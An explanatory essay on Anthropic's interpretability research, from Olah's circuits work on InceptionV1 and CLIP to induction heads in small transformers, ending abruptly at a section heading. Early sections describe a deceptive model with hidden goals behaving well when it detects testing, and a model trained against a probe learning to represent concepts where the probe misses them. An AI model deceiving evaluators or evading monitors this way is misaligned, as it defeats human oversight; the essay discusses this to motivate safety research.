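# Anthropic's bet on interpretability, from circuits research to attribution graphs

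## What Anthropic bet on, and the ideas needed to follow it

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company, in early 2021 after leaving OpenAI. The company makes Claude, a family of large language models. These are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, then trained further to act as assistants. Since its founding, part of the company has worked on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the parts and steps of its internal computation. Chris Olah, one of the co-founders, had already pursued this research at Google and then at OpenAI.

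Such explanations are needed because nobody writes the rules of a language model. In an ordinary program somebody wrote each rule, so somebody can look up why the program did what it did. Training a language model instead adjusts billions of numbers little by little until the outputs are good. Engineers can inspect every one of those numbers, but nobody can tell from them why the model produced one word rather than another. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares the process to growing a plant, where the gardener sets the conditions but the exact structure that grows is hard to predict or explain.

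For many purposes this ignorance is tolerable, because people can test the model's outputs. But testing is unreliable when the model is deceptive. If a model had a goal its developers did not intend and could tell when it was being tested, it would behave well during the test, and its results would look the same as those of a model without such a goal. Amodei compares this kind of testing to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it.

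*Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's fullest early statement of its strategy, argues that success with other safety methods would make interpretability more necessary. If those methods went well, the company expected its models to appear aligned (that is, to appear to pursue the aims their developers intend) even on very hard tests, including "honeypots", which tempt a model to misbehave. Those results would be equally consistent with safety having turned out to be easy and with the model pretending to be aligned. Anthropic judged that telling these two cases apart was nearly impossible by other approaches and "merely very difficult" with interpretability. It called interpretability "a big, risky bet" and hoped for something like a code review, in which auditors go through a model's internals and either find the unsafe part or give strong guarantees that there is none.

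### Four claims

The bet comes down to four claims, which can be checked one by one:

1. A neural network divides into parts that people can understand, and those parts and their connections account for what the network does.
2. The division still works on frontier models, the largest and most capable of their time, as well as on small networks built for study.
3. Looking at the parts reveals problems that testing from outside misses.
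4. The methods mature before models become so powerful that a hidden problem could do grave harm.

Each claim in the bet clearly comes from what Anthropic's staff wrote, though the company did not publish the bet in this form. In 2023, it could support the first claim with understandable parts that some of its staff had found in vision networks, and with early results on small language models. It also named the main obstacle as superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap.

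The second claim was mostly a hope, as Olah (2023) acknowledged in *Interpretability Dreams*. A large model might contain far more concepts than anyone could go through. Olah suggested that the concepts may come in organised families (one neuron for each pairing of a word with a language, for example), and that the same ones may recur across networks, so that work on one model carries over to the next. If not, other AI systems could label the concepts. He was uneasy about this, since people who use AI to check AI must first decide whether to trust the AI doing the checking.

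The third claim is harder to establish than it looks because it is a comparison. Uncovering a model's lie with an internal method does little to support it if a person chatting with the model would have uncovered the lie just as fast. The case for the claim may get stronger as models change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a growing concern at Anthropic that outputs and written reasoning will reveal less, because more of a capable model's computation happens without appearing in words. On the fourth claim, Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and in 2025 he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

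### What happens inside a transformer

Claude and its competitors are transformers, neural networks that handle text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each one. Anthropic's interpretability work starts from the description of this design in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A toy version with three numbers per token is enough to show the main parts.

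Given the text "black cat", the network first looks up a list of numbers for each token, say [0, 1, 0] for "black" and [1, 0, 0] for "cat". Each list is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, rather than replacing what was there, so the stream at any depth equals the starting list plus everything the earlier layers have added.

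Attention heads move information from one position to another. Several of them work side by side in each attention layer, and each goes through three steps. It first computes a value at every position from the stream there; let this head simply take the second number, which is 1 at "black" and 0 at "cat". It then mixes these values according to attention weights, which the head works out separately and which settle how much each position counts. If at "cat" the weights are 0.9 for "black" and 0.1 for "cat" itself, the mixture is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Finally the head adds the result to the stream at "cat", here in the second place:

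[1, 0, 0] + [0, 0.9, 0] = [1, 0.9, 0]

The position for "cat" now carries the information that something black came before it.

After the attention layer comes an MLP layer (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron), which treats every position by itself and consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the stream by its input weights, adds them up together with a fixed offset, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. (Real models mostly use smoother versions of this rule.) Give one neuron the input weights [1, 1, 0] and the offset −1.5:

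| Text | Stream at the last token | Neuron's total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "black cat" | [1, 0.9, 0] | 1 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "white cat" | [1, 0, 0] | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| "black hat" | [0, 0.9, 0] | 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6 | 0 |

The neuron responds to black cats but not to cats or black things alone. The cut-off at zero makes this possible. Without it, a weighted sum that gives zero for "cat" alone, "black" alone and neither would also give zero for the two together. The neuron's output weights then determine what it adds to the stream. If they are [0, 0, 2], it adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to the third number, and the stream becomes [1, 0.9, 0.8]. A later layer can use that third number to make the word "unlucky" more probable, for instance.

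The lists and outputs in this example are activations, which are numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input.

Real models do the same, but on a scale too large to inspect by eye. Elhage and colleagues report that the stream has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, so by the middle of a 50-layer transformer, the stream has received output from 100 times as many neurons as it has numbers.

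The toy is also too tidy, because each place in its list has a meaning of its own. In a real residual stream there is no reason to expect that. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every set of weights that connects to it in the same way, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a list as long as the activation, and reading it means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The direction [1, 1, 0] gives 1.9 on the "black cat" stream before the MLP layer, 1 on "white cat" and 0.9 on "black hat". The higher the score, the further the activation extends that way. (The neuron in the table reads exactly this direction, and then applies its offset and cut-off.)

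One crude way to find a direction is to average a network's activations over many texts about the same thing. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a network of three neurons whose activations on many texts about cats average [0.8, 0, 0.35], which serves as the cat direction. A new activation of [0.7, 0.1, 0.4] then scores 0.56 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.7, while [0.1, 0.9, 0] scores 0.08. Interpretability researchers call a direction a feature when it stands for one recognisable concept or property.

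### Probes, steering and reverse engineering

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect one property they have chosen. They collect activations from texts with and without the property, then fit a direction and a threshold that separate the two groups. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes concept-based methods such as probing, which look for the component that fills a given role, from reverse engineering, which starts from the components and looks for their roles. Reverse engineering has three steps: decompose the network, describe what each piece does, and check the descriptions. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the most ambitious goal of reverse engineering as a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode.

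A probe can detect a feature that the network has not computed. In the toy network, a probe on the stream before the MLP layer, with direction [1, 1, 0] and a threshold of 1.5, separates "black cat" from the other two texts without error. But the stream at that point only holds "cat" and "black" side by side, and the probe combines them. Olah makes the same point about a network that classifies images. The layers just before its dog-head detector detect snouts, fur and eyes, so a probe there will report a dog detector that the network does not yet have. He argues that so much of the computation correlates with any plausible hypothesis that a search starting from the hypothesis will usually find support for it. He therefore works from the bottom up, even though claims about small circuits are much narrower than the questions people care about.

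The objection carries less weight for someone who only wants an alarm. A probe that goes off at black cats is useful whichever part did the combining, as long as it also works in situations unlike the ones it was trained on. It may not, because a network may represent cats in biology, cats as pets and cats in metaphors along different directions, as Astral Codex Ten notes, and a probe trained on one may miss the others. This worry is a little far-fetched for cats but much less so for dishonesty.

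In steering, researchers raise or lower a direction while the network is running and watch how the output changes. In the toy, setting the third number to zero at "black cat" removes the boost to "unlucky", and adding 0.8 there at "white cat" creates one. Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its own models, and the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering is better evidence than a probe's score that later layers use the direction. It does not explain how the network arrived at the concept, and suppressing one concept can damage others that rely on the same parts of the network.

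A detector also stops being useful when developers train the model against it. If they penalise activations that point in the cat direction while still rewarding the model for predicting text about cats, the easiest solution is for the model to represent cats some other way, which the detector would miss. Amodei suggests treating interpretability like a test set, the data that machine-learning researchers hold back from training to get an honest measurement. He writes that developers should be very hesitant to train on its outputs and should not consult it too often to adjust a single production run, because each consultation leaks a little information into the training process.

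A given result may therefore support only part of the bet. A probe that catches a deceptive model when ordinary testing fails is strong evidence for the third claim but almost none for the first, because researchers can train a probe without decomposing the network. A clean decomposition of a small network supports the first claim but provides no evidence for the other three.

### How far "interpretability-first" fits

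Anthropic gave interpretability much more prominence than most AI companies did, but calling the whole company "interpretability-first" overstates the case, because interpretability was one of its three stated aims. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the founders decided to make interpretability a central part of the new company's direction, and documents from the time partly support this. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, it said that it would develop systems that are "steerable, interpretable, and robust". It also listed circuit-based interpretability among seven earlier lines of research by its team, alongside GPT-3 and scaling laws. The announcement of the next round, of $580 million, listed progress on reverse-engineering small language models first, followed by progress on steerability and robustness.

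In its 2023 statement, Anthropic described a portfolio of safety research, because it did not know how hard safety would be. It considered optimistic scenarios, where existing techniques are largely sufficient; intermediate ones, where disaster is plausible but avoidable with a great deal of work; and pessimistic ones, where the problem has no solution. Interpretability was its best bet in what it called "medium-hard" scenarios, which are part of the intermediate range. It expected to make progress in the easier intermediate scenarios by refining methods such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model with AI feedback based on a written set of principles.

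Mechanistic interpretability was also one of six research directions, and Anthropic praised others just as highly. It thought scaling supervision, which uses AI to help people oversee AI, might be the most promising approach to training systems that surpass human abilities. It said much the same of process-oriented learning, which rewards a model for following steps people can understand rather than for the result, for systems up to and somewhat beyond human level. Anthropic added in the statement that interpretability was "just our current direction" and that it would change course if other work looked more promising. Olah called his safety goal a "north star" with a significant chance of not working, and Amodei wrote in a footnote to his essay that interpretability is not the only tool for reducing risk.

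A crude count from late 2026 supports this. Anthropic's *Research* page lists interpretability as one of seven areas, with 35 of the 232 posts (about 15 per cent), against 50 for alignment. Posts are a poor measure of money, staff or computing time, so the count shows little more than that interpretability is one substantial programme among several.

In the 2023 plan, interpretability was meant to find out whether a model that passed every test was actually safe, while the other methods were meant to make models safe or test them from outside. The interpretability team put even more emphasis on understanding models. Lindsey describes its historical focus as a long-term programme to understand neural networks fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. "Reverse engineering first" fairly describes the team for most of its history, until its priorities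 changed in 2026.

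## Circuits in vision models at OpenAI, 2018 to 2021

Olah developed the approach he brought to Anthropic by studying a network that classifies photographs. From 2018, he and a few colleagues on OpenAI's Clarity team, among them Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh, Ludwig Schubert and Michael Petrov, tried to reverse-engineer InceptionV1, an image model that Google researchers had published in 2014. It sorts pictures into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and about a hundred of those categories are kinds of dog. The network has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to examine one by one. From March 2020, the online journal Distill published the results as the "Circuits thread", a series of short articles presented as early exploratory research.

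Olah had worked on the main tool, feature visualization, at Google. In 2015 he, Alexander Mordvintsev and Mike Tyka published dreamlike pictures on Google's research blog, made by altering images until parts of a network responded more strongly. Two years later Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote the standard guide to the technique. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 conference talk on convolutional neural networks, Olah traces it to work from 2009.

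### Reading a network neuron by neuron

A convolutional network applies each neuron at many positions across the image, using the same weights each time. At each position, the neuron receives input from a small patch of the layer below. The connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of weights, one for each place in the patch. As in the toy transformer, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative.

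The team's method had four steps because a single step could leave several explanations open. For example, neuron 4b:409, in one of the middle layers, responds to photographs of dogs, but so would a detector for snouts or for a special fur texture.

1. Optimise an image to excite the neuron. Researchers start from random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, nudge all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeat. For 4b:409 this produces eyes, a snout and fur arranged roughly as a head. Everything in the picture is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the result is evidence about causes.
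2. Check the picture against real photographs. An optimised image shows only what excites the neuron most. The neuron might respond weakly to something quite different, and looking through photographs that excite it to different degrees can reveal that.
3. Read the weights between neurons. Once researchers know what the neurons at both ends respond to, the grid of weights between them becomes legible. Olah compares an unlabelled network to code whose variables have no known meaning, and uses the optimised images as variable names.
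4. Test the account by changing the network. When the team removed a detector for heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

The car detector is the clearest example of reading weights. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, the opening essay of the thread, describe a neuron in layer 4c that takes input from window detectors and wheel detectors in earlier layers. It responds when there are windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. Made-up weights show how that can work. Split the patch into a top and a bottom half. Let a window count +1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, let wheels count the other way round, and let the offset be −1.5:

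| What is in the patch | Windows add | Wheels add | Total with offset | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A house front | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| A cart | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| A car upside down | −1 | −1 | −3.5 | 0 |

The explanation makes predictions that someone could check, for example that an overturned car will not excite the neuron.

The next layer was a surprise. The network had a neuron for cars and nothing else, and it could have passed that signal on to another one. Instead the weights spread the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. They suggested that it saves neurons: as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still work out which of the two was present. (Researchers went back to InceptionV1 in 2026 as part of a dispute over superposition.)

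### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks in general and deliberately worded them strongly. They were following the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of those claims survive in modern biology, and the third was badly wrong.

Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can study and understand them. Many researchers doubted this in 2020. Some thought that image networks relied mainly on texture and that people had misread the neurons that seemed meaningful. In response, Olah and colleagues described curve detectors, a dog-head detector, and high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth, blurry texture on the other, which helps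 to find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) covers them at length. Nobody on the team had expected these neurons, which makes them useful evidence that the researchers weren't only finding what they were looking for.

The claim about circuits is that the weights connecting features are understandable too. Besides the car detector, Olah and colleagues traced how the network recognises dog heads from any angle. Over three layers, it keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and right, each suppressing the other, and later neurons respond to both. This order surprised the team because the network could have detected eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. The evidence is a few examples that the team chose as illustrations, so it cannot show how much of the network is equally orderly.

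The universality claim, that similar features and circuits form in different networks, had the least support, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence for it "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four well-known image networks, and some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They wrote that establishing the claim would require finding matching features over several layers of several models and showing that the same weights connect them, which nobody had done.

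The amount of work researchers face depends heavily on universality. If it holds, they could build a "periodic table of visual features" and reuse it on every new model. If it mostly fails, they would have to pick a few models that matter to society and hope these stop changing every year. Olah later relied on universality in hoping that interpretability could scale to large language models.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

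The most thorough test of the claims about features and circuits examined ten neurons in layer 3b. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose curves because most researchers already accepted that networks contain edge detectors, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, so the team could test the neurons on shapes with a known radius and orientation.

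They studied one neuron, 3b:379, most closely. It fires on about 11 per cent of image patches, usually weakly. Without seeing how strongly each patch had activated the neuron, Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and unrelated images. When the neuron fired strongly, the patch almost always contained a curve of the right orientation. At low activations, the patches were more mixed. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 per cent of the neuron's average output.

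Cammarata and colleagues attributed most of the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. When they visualised which parts of a patch had driven the neuron, many patches labelled "unrelated" turned out to contain faint curves. This check is less independent than it looks, because it builds the visualisation from the neurons that feed into 3b:379, many of which detect lines and curves themselves. The paper concludes only that any second function of these neurons would have to be rare.

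Simple line drawings of curves gave cleaner results, raising the neurons' activations by as much as 24 standard deviations above average. Colour and brightness made little difference. When the team rotated an image, one neuron's activation gradually fell as that of the neuron for the next orientation rose. The ten neurons left two large gaps in their coverage of the circle, which are partly filled by other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations. Barely visible changes in a curve's angle or radius could also shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

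The hand-built replacement was a stricter test, since someone who understands a mechanism should be able to rebuild it. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that simple edge detectors in the natural network feed line detectors and small curve detectors, which feed the ten neurons. Each of the ten has positive weights from smaller detectors that match the curve's direction at each point along it, and negative weights from detectors with the opposite orientation. All ten follow the same design at different rotations, so an explanation of one nearly explains the rest.

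Olah wrote a short Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network according to this recipe, without copying them from InceptionV1. The program set around 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. On drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the artificial neurons responded much like the natural ones. They did not handle variations in colour and texture as well as the originals, and the recipe left out many small weights in InceptionV1 whose role the team did not understand. The result supports the team's account of the main mechanism but does not rule out that the small weights matter.

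### Concepts in CLIP

The Clarity team's last big result before Anthropic got going came from CLIP, a newer and more capable model that OpenAI released in January 2021. CLIP learned to match images from the internet with their captions. In March, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some of its neurons respond to an idea in whatever form it appears. One fires for photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and the written word "spider". Neuroscientists had described similar cells in the human brain in 2005, including one that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her name.

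Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layer and judged 76 per cent of them interpretable. Another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things, and the team could not yet interpret the remaining 6 per cent. Because the sample was so small, the true share of interpretable neurons could lie anywhere between 64 and 88 per cent. The team also made these judgements quickly, using optimised images and the photographs and words that most activated each neuron. They studied one neuron, which responds to Donald Trump, more closely by labelling about 650 images. More than 90 per cent of the images that activated it most strongly were related to him. It fired more weakly for people close to him, such as Mike Pence.

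Studying these neurons also exposed faults in CLIP. The model treats a written word in an image much like the thing it names, so it classified a photograph of a meerkat with the word "iPod" written over it as an iPod, with 95.5 per cent confidence. OpenAI also reported a neuron for the Middle East that was associated with terrorism, and another that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Goh told Fortune (2021) that the findings were perhaps evidence that neural networks are "not as incomprehensible as we might think". The magazine added that such methods could one day help companies learn when a system is likely to fail or show bias.

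This is early support for the claim that looking inside a model turns up problems. It is weaker support for the stronger claim in Anthropic's bet, that looking inside turns up problems which outside testing would miss, because anyone with a pen and paper could have found the iPod trick and nobody compared the two approaches. OpenAI's researchers also failed to find how CLIP represented San Francisco. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from the city, but they found no neuron for it and no obvious combination, such as "California" plus "city". They suspected that the information lay along a direction or in some more complicated shape.

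### What the work left unsolved

The missing San Francisco neuron is an example of a problem that *Zoom In* had already described. Much of a network's information is not stored in single neurons, and many neurons represent more than one thing. InceptionV1 has a neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to activate it show whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny car fronts, so it is not responding to a subtle feature shared by cats and cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make weights very hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues suggested either "unfolding" a trained network into purer features or training networks that do not mix features, but had no working method for either.

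The work was also slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve neurons, but spent months. They argued that the basic function of most neuron families is clear at a glance, and that only the full proof takes so long. That is a fair defence for a catalogue of neurons, but a safety audit would need something closer to the full proof, because auditors need to know whether a component also does something rare and unexpected.

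Olah said in a talk that by mid-2020 the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80 per cent of those in early vision. Early vision is the first five layers, which hold 1,056 neurons. The team therefore understood only about a quarter of the neurons in the later layers, where the network represents objects and animals. Understanding a neuron is also easier than understanding its connections. Olah said that no one understood any non-trivial neural network, and he proposed fully understanding InceptionV1 as a challenge for the field. He also noted that some networks, such as those trained to play Atari games, mostly did not seem to learn meaningful features.

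Polysemantic neurons delayed the project for years. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes them as a significant barrier to the original work. The paper used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary, to find curve detectors that the neuron-by-neuron study had missed.

By then Olah had long since left OpenAI. He was the only author of *Zoom In* among Anthropic's founders, though the essay thanks his colleagues Dario and Daniela Amodei for their support. The March 2021 paper by Goh and colleagues still lists Goh, Cammarata and Petrov at OpenAI and gives no employer for Olah or Schubert. Olah mostly took to Anthropic a way of working, which was to start from the parts of a network, read the weights between them and test the resulting explanation by changing the network. He also took the unsolved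 problem of superposition. It was unclear how much of this would carry over to language models, whose attention heads have no counterpart in InceptionV1.

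## Reverse-engineering small language models at Anthropic, 2021 and 2022

Anthropic's interpretability team began with language models far too simple for practical use. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and removed the MLP layers, leaving only attention. Work on vision networks had not prepared researchers for attention heads, so there was a good case for studying them alone. The team had also made much less progress on MLP layers, and it called their absence a major weakness of the work.

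### Where a head attends and what it copies

In the toy transformer, the head at "cat" had attention weights of 0.9 for "black" and 0.1 for "cat" itself. A real head computes these weights from the residual stream. At every position it produces two short lists of numbers, a query and a key. To score an earlier position, it multiplies the current position's query by the earlier position's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

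Elhage and colleagues separated this calculation from the rest of what a head does. The query and key weights form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output weights form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies once it attends somewhere. Researchers can study either circuit without the other. One way to see this is to run the model twice, saving all the attention weights from the first run and forcing the model to reuse them in the second. In the second run, an attention-only model just adds up a separate contribution from each token. (Anthropic's later attribution graphs also freeze attention in this way, which leaves open why a head attended where it did.)

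### The output as a sum over paths

A one-layer attention-only transformer does three things in a row. It looks up a starting list of numbers for each token (the embedding, $W_E$), lets the heads add to the stream, and converts the result into a score for every possible next token (the unembedding, $W_U$). These scores, called logits, determine the probabilities of the next token. With attention frozen, all three steps are multiplications, so they multiply out like brackets in school algebra, where a(1 + b)c becomes ac + abc:

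$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \; + \; \sum_h A^h \otimes \left(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\right)$$

T stands for the logits. In each term, the factor to the left of ⊗ describes how information moves between positions, and the factor to the right describes what happens to the list of numbers at a position.

- $\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E$ is the direct path, on which a token goes from embedding to output without passing through any head. "Id" means that nothing moves between positions. This term can only use the current token, so it mostly learns which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".
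- $A^h \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^h W_E)$ is the path through head h, and there is one such term for each head. $A^h$ is the grid of attention weights from the QK circuit. The bracket describes what happens to an attended token: the model embeds it, passes it through the head's OV circuit, and reads off the effect on the next-token scores.

The attention weights also depend only on the tokens: $A^h = \mathrm{softmax}(t^T W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E\, t)$, where t is the text as a list of tokens. The whole model therefore reduces to tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary.

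Elhage and colleagues read these tables as "skip-trigrams", rules about three tokens, the first of which may appear some distance before the other two. For instance, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", the model raises the probability of "mind". Most heads mainly copied, making a token more likely to appear again where it would plausibly fit. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model did this.

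The tables also explained a type of mistake. If a head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit can make both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit can make "keep" raise both "mind" and "bay", but the OV circuit has no information about which word attended to "keep", so the mistake follows directly from the weights. The team did not measure how much such errors affected the model's performance.

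Whether this counts as understanding the model depends on what one expects. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single expanded OV table has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding to knowing how to query a large database. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but nobody can hold all the table's entries in their head.

### How two heads complete a pattern

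In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. In the small models the team studied, this mainly produced induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Given the nonsense sequence "plum taxi seven plum", two heads working together predict "taxi", because it followed "plum" earlier.

A previous-token head in the first layer adds information about the preceding token to the stream at each position. The induction head, in the second layer, builds its keys from that added information and its query from the current token, "plum". Its QK circuit gives a high score where the two match. Suppose a match scores 4 and everything else scores 0:

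| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Score against the query "plum" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plum | nothing before it | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | taxi | "plum came before" | 4 | 0.95 |
| 3 | seven | "taxi came before" | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | plum | "seven came before" | 0 | 0.02 |

The OV circuit then copies the attended tokens by raising their logits in proportion to the attention each receives. If full attention raises a token's logit by 5, "taxi", with 0.95 of the attention, gains about 4.7, while "plum" gains 0.2 and "seven" 0.1. The model now strongly favours "taxi".

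An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot do this, because a head's score for a position depends only on the current token and the token at that position. It could attend from "plum" to "taxi" only if it had learned in training that "taxi" often follows "plum". An induction head does not rely on such learned pairings, so Elhage and colleagues tested theirs on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

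The team also checked the weights. An OV circuit that copies should make groups of tokens raise their own probability, which corresponds to positive eigenvalues. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a table of weights stretches an input whose direction it otherwise leaves unchanged.) A QK circuit that matches a token with an earlier copy should also have positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both tests.

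One diagram in the paper later turned out to be wrong because of a bug in the team's software. It showed the induction heads relying on a single earlier head, but the corrected version shows that two of them also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic mechanism was the same, but the model was more complicated than the team had thought.

### The sudden change during training

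In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) suggested that induction heads, which can copy even nonsense text, might also account for most in-context learning in models of every size. In-context learning is a language model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, including picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt.

Anthropic's researchers studied 34 transformers, saving copies at many points in training. Some were small, with one to six layers, with or without MLP layers. Six were full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. To measure in-context learning, the researchers compared each model's average loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next, so lower is better.

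The gap was less than 0.15 early in training, then jumped to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models went through none of these changes.

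The changes in individual predictions also fitted the theory. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

A common cause could explain this timing, so Olsson and colleagues ran two kinds of intervention. They changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one, which replaces the previous-token head and removes the need for a second layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. The team also removed attention heads one at a time from small models at different points in training, more than 50,000 times in total. In attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning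 depended on induction heads.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a stricter test of the mechanism on two-layer models and described it in a comment published with the work of Olsson and colleagues. He replaced the heads' attention patterns with idealised ones and measured how much of the performance lost by removing each head they recovered. An exact previous-token pattern recovered 99 per cent for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule recovered about 65 per cent, and allowing it to match two preceding tokens raised this to about 75 per cent, leaving about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

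### Why the case is weaker for large models

In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copied random sequences also helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word that should come next in another language. Another worked on a made-up task in which lines such as "June grape" and "blue pear" were each labelled with a number for their category. It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, compared with roughly a quarter if its attention had been spread evenly. These heads seem to match things that are similar in meaning as well as identical tokens. But the team hand-picked the examples, so they don't show how much of the model's in-context learning works this way.

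Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The main gap is that the team did not remove heads from the full-scale models, because the computation required grows faster than model size. It also had only 14 or 15 saved copies of each of these models, compared with 200 of each small one, so a close match in timing is weaker evidence. Induction heads need layers to work together, and if large models learn to combine layers during this window, other mechanisms that need several layers could appear at the same time and produce much of the in-context learning. Larger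 models also have more heads available for such mechanisms.

Even in small models, MLP layers make the effect of removing an attention head harder to interpret, because in-context learning may come from heads and MLP layers acting together.

The in-context learning score was about the same for a two-layer model as for the 13-billion-parameter one, even though the larger model predicted better at every position. Large models gained most of their advantage in the first ten tokens. A constant score therefore does not show that the same mechanism produces it throughout training or at every size.

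The definition of induction heads is also a problem. The team could not read the weights of large models, so it identified induction heads there by their behaviour on repeated random text. This behaviour does not establish that a large model contains the small model's circuit. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the team saw signs that some heads produce the same behaviour in a different way. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the next position.

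Olsson and colleagues also linked their work to safety. Some researchers worry about mesa-optimisation, in which a model develops its own optimisation process that might pursue unintended aims. The team saw no evidence of this and concluded that induction heads were the main mechanism, at least in small models. That is reassuring only about those models, and induction heads and mesa-optimisation may be compatible. In a 2023 note added to Elhage and colleagues' paper, Olah mentions work by von Oswald and colleagues, who showed that repeating a mechanism like an induction head can imitate gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

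### Why MLP layers stopped the method

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected to understand less than the remaining third.

Multiplying out the network does not work for an MLP layer because each neuron has a cut-off. The toy neuron for black cats needed that cut-off to ignore cats that were not black and black things that were not cats, so its output cannot be split into separate contributions from "black" and "cat".

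The alternative was to work out what each neuron responds to, as the Clarity team had done with InceptionV1, but the language model neurons were much harder to interpret. The main exceptions were about 5 per cent of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. The team suspected that superposition was making the neurons hard to interpret. In his 2023 note, Olah wrote that Black and colleagues had also found typical neurons in language models to be polysemantic, and that the team was relieved not to be alone.

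### The reassessment of July 2025

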